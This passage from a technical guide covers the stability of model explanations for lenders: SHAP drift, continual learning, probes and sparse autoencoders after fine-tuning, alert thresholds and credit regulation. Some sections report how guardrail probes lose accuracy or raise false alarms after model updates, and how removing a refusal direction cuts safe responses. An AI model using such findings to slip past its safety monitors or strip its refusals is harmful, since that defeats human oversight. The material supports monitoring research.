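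Their method, CDLEEDS, groups similar records and stores the score minus the baseline for up to 200 recent records in each group. It then uses a t-test to compare the older half with the newer half, and a significant difference means that the group's explanations need recalculating. Haug and colleagues followed 100 people or records in each of four streams, using a logistic regression that kept learning:

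| Data | Recalculations avoided | Average deviation from the true SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80% | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | 96% | 0.16 |
| TüEyeQ (IQ test answers) | 96% | 0.45 |
| Electricity prices | 56% | 0.11 |

They call the deviations negligible because some attributions were as large as 17.5 or −24. But those are extreme values, and an error of 0.1 can easily reorder two reasons with similar attributions. A lender would need to know how often the top reasons were wrong, which the average deviation does not show.

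CDLEEDS can also miss changes in individual attributions that cancel out, because these leave the total unchanged. The applicant's score was 0.95 above average both before and after the update, even though 0.30 moved from her debt ratio to her credit history. If similar applicants' attributions had changed in the same way, CDLEEDS would have kept the outdated explanation. A change in the total does show that some attribution has changed, so CDLEEDS is better used to decide which explanations to recalculate first, with periodic recalculation of a random sample to look for changes it missed.

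### Learning new tasks without losing old explanations

In continual learning, a model trains on a series of tasks and often forgets the earlier ones. Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024), in *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, tested whether explanations deteriorate too. They trained neural networks on images and spoken commands, introducing two new classes at a time. They then explained examples from the first two classes and compared these explanations with those of an offline model trained on all the classes together.

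Simple fine-tuning on each new task cut accuracy to about 20 per cent, and the explanations shifted towards the most recent classes. Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data, restored much of the accuracy and usually brought the explanations closer to the offline model's.

Similar accuracy did not guarantee similar explanations. The table gives results for the spoken commands, using GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The explanation distance measures how much the patterns of positive attributions differ after averaging over four neighbouring time steps. There is one figure for each of the two classes.

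| Network | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Accuracy: replay | Explanation distance: fine-tuning | Explanation distance: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fully trained | 18% | 90% | 0.52, 0.52 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Echo-state network, mostly untrained | 18% | 94% | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.08, 0.15 |
| Convolutional network | 18% | 92% | 0.34, 0.40 | 0.11, 0.22 |

Replay protected the LSTM's accuracy but hardly changed its explanations by this measure. Cossu and colleagues conclude that networks whose recurrent part stays at its random starting values, such as the echo-state network, have less explanation drift. But the echo-state network had almost the same low distance with fine-tuning, even though it had forgotten most of what it had learned. Its low distance may therefore reflect its fixed recurrent part more than it reflects preserving sound reasons. Training a second offline model with another seed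 would show how much distance to expect between two models that have forgotten nothing.

Some developers try to prevent drift by storing the model's earlier explanations and penalising departures from them during training. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, point out that this can preserve mistakes. If an image classifier relies on background foliage to recognise a bird when the explanation is stored, the penalty trains it to keep doing so. Their alternative uses a language model to list visible features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a separate program to find them in the image, so the training target doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned.

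A lender that penalises a new credit model for giving different explanations from the old one risks preserving the old model's faults. If the old model relied on a proxy for a protected characteristic, the new one may do the same, and the release check would still show little change. Before making the old explanations a target for the new model, the lender should therefore test whether they are faithful to the old model and review whether a credit model should use the features they identify at all.

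## Testing explanations of language models after fine-tuning

A lender might use a language model to sort customers' letters into complaints and requests for help with repayments. The features are the words in each letter, or tokens, which are the words and word fragments into which the model divides text. Unlike the debt ratio in a loan application, a word such as "overdraft" appears in only some letters, so the lender has to compare explanations for each letter separately before averaging the results. If an update changes how the model divides text, the lender also has to add up the attributions of each word's tokens before making the comparison.

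Companies rarely train a language model from scratch. They take one that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of their own task. If they rent a hosted model, the provider may replace it, and they usually can't inspect the old version or the new one.

### Two hundred versions of one classifier

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured how much word attributions depend on chance during fine-tuning. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the same language model 200 times, changing only the random seed, which controlled the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the final layer and which units dropout randomly switched off.

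They kept only models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy, and only texts that all of these models classified alike. They then explained each classification with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed, until every token has a share. LRP is deterministic, so explainer noise doesn't affect the results. The stability score for a text is

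**MCWME = average over all models of r(one model's explanation, mean of the other models' explanations)**

where r is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across the text's tokens. Random explanations would score about 0.

The first dataset had 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, which differed only in whether the sentence contained "John" or "James". The others changed the word order, the class or the task:

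| Task | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| "John" or "James", normal word order | 100% | Close to 1 |
| The same sentences with shuffled words | 100% | Slightly lower |
| "John" or a random word, for sentences without "John" | Perfect accuracy possible | About 0.7 |
| Astrophysics or mathematics abstracts | 99.8% | Higher than for press articles |
| News or opinion in French press articles | About 96% | Lower, and different for the two classes |

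Word order had the smallest effect, though it was statistically significant for all but one of the texts tested. The class had a larger effect, because LRP can assign relevance only to words that are present. If the lender's model classifies a text as a request for help mainly because it lacks angry words, LRP has no obvious words to highlight, and different models distribute the relevance differently. The task had the largest effect. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of abstract have more distinctive vocabularies than news and opinion, but the press articles were also longer and in another language.

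As with cosine similarity, one dominant word, such as "John", can keep the score high even when the explanations disagree about all the others. A score of 0.7 also overstates how closely two individual models agree, because averaging the other models' explanations removes most of their noise. With many models whose explanations vary by similar amounts, the score is roughly the square root of the average correlation between pairs, so 0.7 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between the explanations from the lender's current model and those from its replacement.

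### Probes after an update

Other explanations come from a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that reads these activations and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. The lender could train one to detect signs of financial distress. Fine-tuning the model changes its activations but not the probe's weights.

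*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) froze probes trained on two open models and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. The table gives the share of tests in which the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Share with a large fall |
|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) | 2% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | 43% |
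| Fine-tuning a quantised model (QLoRA) | 54% |

The frequency of large falls in performance also varied by property, from 57 per cent of tests for probes that detected private information to 8 per cent for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the models but in a different form.

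Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and tested them on eight successors. AUC changed only slightly, by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC, so comparing directions is a poor substitute for testing the probe.

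Part of the disagreement may come from where the probes read the activations. Duan used the last token of the formatted prompt, just before the model answers, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the text itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares such positions using probes for authorship. These probes transferred between base and final models with little loss at positions within the text, but only partly at the position where the answer forms. Duan and Tsatsos also used different kinds of fine-tuning, so position can't be the whole explanation.

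A probe can also remain stable after an update because it only detects alarming words, which don't change with the model. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

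### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

AUC measures how often harmful prompts score above harmless ones, so it doesn't change when an update raises every score by the same amount. But such an update can cause a fixed threshold to flag many more harmless prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1 per cent of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 15 per cent.

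Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a case almost this extreme. After one update, false alarms rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, although the AUC moved by no more than 0.006 in any of their 18 main comparisons. Four of these comparisons involved successive releases of a chat model, which are the closest evidence here to a provider's update:

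| Release | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected: before | Harmful prompts detected: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% |
| Llama 8B, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen 7B, 2 to 2.5 | 1.0 | 74% | 70% |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 | 73% | 74% |

The Mistral probe raised fewer false alarms but began to miss most harmful prompts, so it would have seemed better if judged only by false alarms. Two of the updates also changed the default system prompt, so the new weights may not account for the whole difference.

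Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts required no new labels and brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the first nine comparisons. Duan had instead repaired probes by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which restored enough AUC in all 111 damaged cases. When Shire and Kim tried this with one common fitting method, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. The lender should therefore check the AUC and the error rates at the threshold separately.

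### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

A probe looks for a property that someone has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features without being told what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

**activation ≈ constant + Σ strength × direction**

Analysts then describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to percentages, another to legal disclaimers.

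These dictionaries depend heavily on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same data in the same order. Because features have no natural order, they matched them one to one across each pair to maximize total similarity. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activation. They counted a feature as shared if matching on each direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

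By this standard, two autoencoders for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one. Many of these had clear descriptions, so an analyst can't identify an unstable feature by how sensible its description sounds.

In a more encouraging reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The smaller dictionary probably raised the average, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

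Removing the unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The test removed fewer stable features because unstable ones activate more rarely. As a group, each run's unstable features covered much the same region of activation space, but they divided it differently from run to run. The lender could therefore trust a group of such features more than any one of them, as with correlated features in a loan model.

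An autoencoder can also perform well when trained on too little data for its features to be reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type rebuilt activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token version but shared only 2 per cent of its features with it. With 50 million, it shared 29 per cent. Looser matching can pair features that respond to different things. In one moderately similar pair, one feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

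### Old features in a fine-tuned model

To see what fine-tuning changed, the lender should run the old autoencoder on both the original and fine-tuned models. Training a new one would mix changes in the model with the seed effects just described. This approach requires the old autoencoder to fit the new model's activations, which it often does. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders trained on base models performed 7 to 8 per cent worse on chat models. Most of that loss came from switching to conversational text, and only 2 to 3 per cent from the change of model.

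Reconstruction can be good even when different features are active. For tokens whose activations had changed substantially, the overlap between the features active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in a small Gemma model. After fine-tuning on a reasoning task, raw activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.56. Some of that drop may be an artefact of the autoencoder, which sets any feature below a cut-off to zero, so a tiny change near the cut-off can switch a feature off.

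Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They chose the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in a chat model, used them to approximate the direction that controls refusals, and removed that direction. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100 to about 10 per cent. When they used 64 features chosen from the base model instead, the share fell only to about 70 per cent. The two lists had five features in common. Base models don't refuse requests as chat models do, so this is an extreme case, but a list of important features saved before fine-tuning could be a poor guide to the new model.

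### Monitoring at Barclays

Banks are already exploring these methods. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays argued for using them on financial language models in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). In October 2026 they discussed monitoring AI this way in a Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. According to gentic.news' *SAEs predict agent tool failures*, their May 2026 paper applies autoencoders and probes to AI agents, which can call outside tools such as databases. Before the agent acts, one probe predicts whether it needs a tool and another sorts the risk into three tiers. They tested the method on the open models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

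The timing is useful because an early mistake can affect everything the agent does next. The method combines autoencoder features and probes, but the features can depend on the seed, and the probes' thresholds can fail after an update. A bank that fine-tuned or replaced the agent's model would need to retest both.

### A test procedure

1. Save a fixed set of prompts, including the system text and formatting, and record the exact model version.
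2. Fine-tune the old model several times with different seeds and compare the word attributions on those prompts. This shows how much they vary without an update.
3. Train the probe or autoencoder at least five times on the old model. Match the autoencoders' features and keep those that reappear in every run. With five runs, a feature that reappears only half the time still has a 6 per cent chance of passing.
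4. Run the frozen probe or autoencoder on the new model. Check the probe's AUC and error rates, or the autoencoder's reconstruction error and active features.
5. Train a new probe on the new model. If it works where the old one fails, the information has moved rather than disappeared.
6. Check faithfulness on the new model by removing the highlighted words or suppressing the features, and compare the effect with that of random words or equally active features.

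Step 6 matters especially for probes, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

### What the lender can test without the weights

| Test | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Compare answers to fixed prompts | Answers |
| Remove words, or run LIME or kernel SHAP on them | Answers, preferably with probabilities |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
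| LRP and gradients | Weights |
| Probes and autoencoders | Activations, which in practice usually means the weights |
| Suppress a feature | Weights and the ability to alter activations |

With a hosted model, the lender can test whether the same words still change the answer, but not whether the same internal features produce it. The lender could prompt each version to explain its answer and compare the explanations, but even consistent explanations may be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

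A hosted model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so the lender should repeat each prompt before treating a difference as the result of an update. If the provider offers dated versions, the lender can run the old and new models side by side before switching. If the provider replaces the model without notice, the lender can compare the new model's answers only with saved answers from the old one.

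## Setting alert limits, tracing an alarm and responding

Every test so far produces a number, and the lender has to decide which values should trigger an investigation. Borrowed limits such as 0.2 for PSI or 0.90 for NDCG can raise constant false alarms on one model and miss a complete change of reasons on another. Zafar and colleagues leave FMMO's limits for top-k overlap and rank agreement to the user and warn only that requiring perfect agreement can be too strict in practice. A lender can instead base its limits on how much its own explanations vary when nothing is wrong.

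### Deriving a limit

For live monitoring, the lender chooses a period with no known drift and divides it into windows as long as the live ones. It compares each window with the reference sample, using the same metric and sample sizes as the live monitor, and sorts the results. If the limit is the k-th largest of n results, then

**chance that the next drift-free window exceeds the limit = k ÷ (n + 1)**

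With 39 weekly windows, setting the alert limit at the second-largest result gives a false-alarm rate of 2/40, or 5 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent needs 99 windows, or nearly two years of data. These rates assume that the next window varies in the same way as the earlier ones.

The lender can draw random windows from the whole period to get as many comparisons as it wants, and this works as a quick first check. But each window mixes January's applicants with June's, which removes the ordinary variation between weeks and makes the alert limit too low.

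For model updates, the lender sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the differences between the current model's explanations and those of many harmless retrainings. These comparisons have to be made under the same conditions as the release check. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on the breast cancer data, each with its own split into training and test records. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 changed order in more than 10 per cent of comparisons. When all the models shared one split and only the seed differed, the number fell to 102. A limit based on varying test records would therefore be too loose for a check that uses a fixed reference set. A limit based only on seeds can be too tight, and it would be zero for a deterministic training program.

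The same approach can show how much of the alert limit comes from the explainer. When Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different backgrounds of 50 records, 47 pairs were unstable by the same standard, compared with 380 across 20 separately trained networks. Most of the variation came from training, so a larger background would barely lower the limit in this case.

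### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a larger loan model has 50 features and the lender tests each one's attributions every week at the 5 per cent level. With no drift, it can expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. Staff who investigate that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

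The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 50 features tested weekly, a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001 for each feature keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week at or below 5 per cent, even when the features are correlated. That still allows false alarms in two or three weeks a year, and the stricter threshold makes small real changes harder to detect.

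The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags, rather than the chance of having any. The lender sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

**i-th smallest p-value ≤ (i ÷ number of tests) × permitted share of false alarms**

and flags the first i features. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0018, 0.0029 and 0.02, the rest are larger still, and the permitted share is 5 per cent. The thresholds for the first four are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the procedure flags three features, whereas Bonferroni flags only one. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related, which attributions may not be, because they have to add up to the score.

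A simpler method avoids p-values. In each drift-free window, the lender divides every feature's change by that feature's usual variation and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima is a single limit for all 50 features. It accounts for correlations between the features because the real windows contain them.

The lender could also wait to raise an alarm until a feature exceeds its limit two weeks running. If the weeks were independent, 50 features tested at 5 per cent would then give 50 × 0.05² = 0.125 false alarms a week, or about one every two months. The real figure will be higher, because every week is compared with the same reference sample. If that sample contains unusually low debt ratios, the ratios in every later week will look high.

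### Window size and seasons

A small window misses real changes because its average is noisy. In the five-feature loan model, the debt attribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over 100 applicants has a standard error of 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would be hard to detect with 100 applicants because it is only one standard error, but with 2,500 applicants it would be five.

Very large windows have the opposite problem. An ordinary significance test assumes that only sampling causes the average to vary, but real weeks also differ slightly from each other. Suppose harmless weekly differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the reference sample is large enough for its own error to be negligible:

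| Applicants per week | Standard error from sampling | Actual standard deviation between weeks | Ordinary weeks that a 5% test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 88% |

The test correctly detects that the averages differ, but the differences don't matter. A limit derived from real weeks avoids this problem because it never falls below the usual weekly variation. The lender can add a limit based on consequences and investigate only if the share of refusals with a particular leading reason has also moved by, say, two percentage points.

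Small groups may need longer windows. If a group has 20 refusals a week, a window of 1,000 refusals takes almost a year to fill. With a smaller window, the lender would get warnings sooner, but they would be noisier.

Seasonal patterns can trigger the same false alarm every year. If Christmas spending raises card utilisation each December, a limit set on data from March to October will flag every December as drift. The lender can compare December with the previous December, or subtract each month's usual average before testing. Three years of data contain only three Decembers, which is too few to estimate a percentile, but the lender can pool every month's deviations from its usual average. As with model releases, it should also keep a comparison with the original reference period.

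### Crossing models with data

Suppose card utilisation's share of global importance has risen from 0.19 to 0.30 since the last release, and both the model and the applicants have changed. The lender can separate the two by explaining the old and the new applications with each model, using the same background and explainer settings throughout:

| | Old applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|
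| **Old model** | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| **New model** | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Changing the data first and then the model assigns 0.02 to the data and 0.09 to the model. Changing the model first assigns 0.08 to the model and 0.03 to the data. Neither order is more correct, so the lender averages them:

**data effect = ½ × [(0.21 − 0.19) + (0.30 − 0.27)] = 0.025**

**model effect = ½ × [(0.27 − 0.19) + (0.30 − 0.21)] = 0.085**

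The two effects are Shapley values, with the data and the model as contributors, so they add up to the full change of 0.11. The lender then compares each effect with its own limit. If ordinary weeks and harmless retrainings each move the share by up to 0.03, only the model effect needs an explanation.

The four cells are worth calculating even when the total hasn't changed. If they were 0.19, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.19 in the same order, the change in data would have added 0.05 and the change in model would have subtracted the same amount.

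The model effect combines the effects of newer training data and any changes in the training recipe. To separate them, the lender can train a third model with the old recipe on the new training data. If card utilisation has a share of 0.25 for this model on the old applications, the new training data accounts for 0.06 of the rise from 0.19 to 0.27 and the recipe for 0.02. The lender can repeat each training run with several seeds to check whether differences this small exceed the random variation between runs.

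When no one has released a new model, the lender should first recompute the attributions for the reference set on the live system, to rule out a change in the software, the model file or the background. If they match the stored ones, apart from explainer noise, the cause is in the incoming records, and the lender should check these for faults before looking for a change in the applicants. For example, if a credit bureau's feed fails and the program fills in the average card utilisation, the affected applicants all get an attribution of exactly zero for that feature, so a sudden cluster of zeros is a useful warning sign.

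### Automating the diagnosis

Once the lender has ruled out a fault, it has to find out which applicants have changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, traces a change in a fixed model's average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population, using the questions in a decision tree to define subgroups.

Suppose a small tree gives unemployed applicants a default risk of 0.40, employed applicants on low incomes 0.30 and other employed applicants 0.10:

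| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants in employment | 80% | 70% |
| Share of employed applicants on low incomes | 25% | 50% |
| Average predicted risk | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Changing only employment raises the average to 0.225, and changing only incomes raises it to 0.24. Averaging over both orders, as in the two-by-two table, attributes 0.0225 of the increase to employment and 0.0375 to lower incomes among the employed. ShapShift uses conditional shares, such as the share of employed applicants who are on low incomes, because each can change without forcing a change in the others. Changing the share of all applicants who are both employed and on low incomes would require an arbitrary adjustment to the other groups.

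In an ensemble, no single tree determines the prediction, so ShapShift analyses each tree separately, adds an "unexplained" term for changes it can't account for, and reports the tree with the smallest one. Bewley and colleagues applied this to a random forest of 100 trees that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant. The average prediction fell by 0.253 between cases from January 1989 and later cases. The unexplained share of this fall ranged from 31.2 per cent for the worst tree to 0.4 per cent for the best. The analysis of the best tree attributed most of the fall to one change in the cells' nucleoli. The whole analysis took about a second. For neural networks, ShapShift trains a separate decision tree as a stand-in.

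A small unexplained share doesn't make the explanation unique. Two trees might each leave less than 1 per cent unexplained but divide the population by different features, and a slightly different sample could change which one ranks first. A lender should therefore compare the best few trees. ShapShift also explains only the average prediction, so it can't help when the reasons have changed but the average hasn't.

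*DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026), a system for sales forecasts, automates more of the process, including the repair. Its four detectors look for rising forecast errors, changes in the inputs, unusual patterns in the errors, and a sustained shift in the errors. If at least three detect a problem, DriftGuard compares average SHAP values before and after the drift and breaks down the damage by product, shop and region. It then retrains only the worst-affected models on 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of data, choosing the period by weighing validation error against the computing required.

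Alam and colleagues tested it on 30,490 series of Walmart sales, adding artificial drift to a random 20 per cent of products. DriftGuard detected 97.8 per cent of the drift events, after an average of 4.2 days, with a false-positive rate of 3.2 per cent. The error detector alone found 92 per cent and took 12 days. The table shows the forecast error, measured as total absolute error divided by total sales:

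| Drift | Before drift | After drift | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.048 | 0.126 | 0.069 |
| Severe | 0.048 | 0.217 | 0.098 |
| Overall figure | 0.048 | 0.192 | 0.057 |

The overall figure after retraining is lower than the figure for even mild drift, which is hard to reconcile with the other two rows. DriftGuard calls for human review in severe cases, where retraining recovered only part of the accuracy.

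The meaning of the false-positive rate depends on whether each test covers the whole system or a single series. Alam and colleagues equate a rate of 3.2 per cent with about one unnecessary retraining a month, which is consistent with one test a day for the whole system. If the rate applied to each series separately, there would be about 976 false alarms a day.

The evidence is weakest for diagnosis. Alam and colleagues created the drift themselves, so they knew its cause, but they did not measure how often the SHAP comparison identified that cause. They also interpret a rise in a feature's SHAP value as a cause of the extra error, although SHAP values explain the forecast, not its error. If a recession cuts sales, the forecasts change because last week's sales were lower, so SHAP will attribute the change to last week's sales and not to the recession.

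A lender could not copy the design directly because three of the four detectors need actual outcomes, which arrive daily in a shop but take a year or more for loans. Until the outcomes arrived, only the input detector could vote, so the system could not reach three votes.

### Matching the response to the cause

| What the evidence shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Stored reference explanations no longer reproduce, although nobody released a model | Restore the right software, model file or background, then regenerate explanations made since the fault |
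| Values from one source changed suddenly | Repair the data, rescore the affected applications and correct any wrong decisions or letters |
| The applicants have changed, but the model still works acceptably | Accept the change and record the evidence |
| Outcomes show that the same records now carry a different risk | Retrain and run the release check |
| A sound update changed the model's reasons | Accept the justified change and regenerate any explanations that staff use to describe the current model |
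| An update changed the reasons beyond the limit, and nobody can justify it | Stop the release or roll back |
| Correlated features changed places, as they do in harmless retrainings | Report a tie in global reports |

Retraining should not be the automatic response to an alarm. If the lender retrains on a month in which a broken feed replaced card utilisation with its average, the new model will underestimate how much utilisation matters. A short, recent training window is also a problem because few of the borrowers who will eventually default have done so yet.

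Rolling back works only if the old model still runs on the current data format and is still accurate enough. The lender must also keep the newer model to explain the decisions that model was used to make.

Before reporting a tie, the lender can look for unstable pairs with a quick test from Caraker and colleagues that compares how many trees in a single boosted model use each feature. On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs the test flagged were unstable, but it found only 27 per cent of all unstable pairs. On data with many features, as few as half of the flagged pairs were unstable. The lender therefore needs to confirm flagged pairs with several retrained models and can't assume that unflagged pairs are stable. Caraker and colleagues advise repeating the full test after any change to the data, features or settings.

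A US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, so a letter may be due before an investigation is finished. If an alarm casts doubt on the explainer, the lender needs a fallback, such as calculating the reasons in the letter with an earlier, verified version of the software.

### What the record must contain

Someone who was not involved should be able to reproduce an old explanation and see why the lender acted on an alarm or ignored it. That requires:

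- the versions of the model, code and explainer, with all settings
- the seeds for training and for the explainer
- the training data, the background dataset and the reference set with its stored attributions
- each limit, with the metric, window size and drift-free comparisons behind it
- each alarm, the evidence, the decision, its date and the person responsible, even when the decision was to do nothing

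A recorded seed is not enough to reproduce the reasons in a letter, because a different software version can draw different random numbers from the same seed. The lender can test its records by choosing past letters at random and recalculating their reasons. If all 59 letters in a sample of 59 match, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all its letters would match.

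According to the CFPB, US consumer credit rules require lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate an application, the notice and the stated reasons for 25 months. It is sensible to keep seeds and background datasets for at least as long, although the rules don't mention them, because without them the lender may be unable to show where the stated reasons came from.

### What the rules require in December 2026

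None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how far explanations may change:

| Rules | Reasons or transparency | Monitoring | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse-action notices | Specific, accurate reasons for each refusal | No explicit duty to monitor explanations | Binding |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Interpretability measures are one option for validation | Ongoing monitoring against the bank's own thresholds | Not enforceable |
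| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Users must be able to interpret the output | Providers must monitor systems after release | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |

The US notice rules come closest to addressing the content of an explanation. The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to disclose every principal reason and to give only reasons that match the factors actually scored. It doesn't fix the number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender can therefore usually list both features if two are tied for second place.

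The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. In the loan model, this means changing the background. Compared with all applicants, the applicant's attributions were 0.50 for debt and 0.30 for card utilisation. If applicants who only just passed have an average debt ratio of 2.7 and an average utilisation of 0.55, the attributions become 0.15 and 0.25, and card utilisation becomes the main reason. The rules therefore don't require every reasonable method to produce the same reasons. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar", but the commentary gives no measure of similarity.

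The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with a later circular on the same subject. Its Federal Register notice (2025) describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The underlying regulation, Regulation B, still requires specific reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main amendments that took effect in July 2026, which include the removal of the disparate-impact test for discrimination but no change to the rules on reasons.

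The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance for banks that had been in force since 2011. It describes ongoing monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. It suggests that banks consider adjusting or redeveloping a model whose results stay outside their thresholds. These thresholds concern performance, and the guidance doesn't mention the stability of explanations. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover agents like those in the Barclays research. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management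 Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The EU's AI Act treats assessing loan applications as a high-risk use, as Euronews (2025) reported when the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such uses. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. The rules for the category that includes credit scoring will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. From then, Article 13 will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model will have the duties of both provider and user.

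Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 already implies a duty to disclose unstable rankings, because it requires providers to document foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Their reading, which they note no regulator has reviewed, is plausible when instability changes the reasons given to refused applicants, but much less so when two nearly identical features swap ranks in an internal report. They go too far in saying that SHAP rankings from a single model fail the transparency requirement whenever features are correlated. Such a ranking can describe the deployed model accurately even if another model would have produced a different one.
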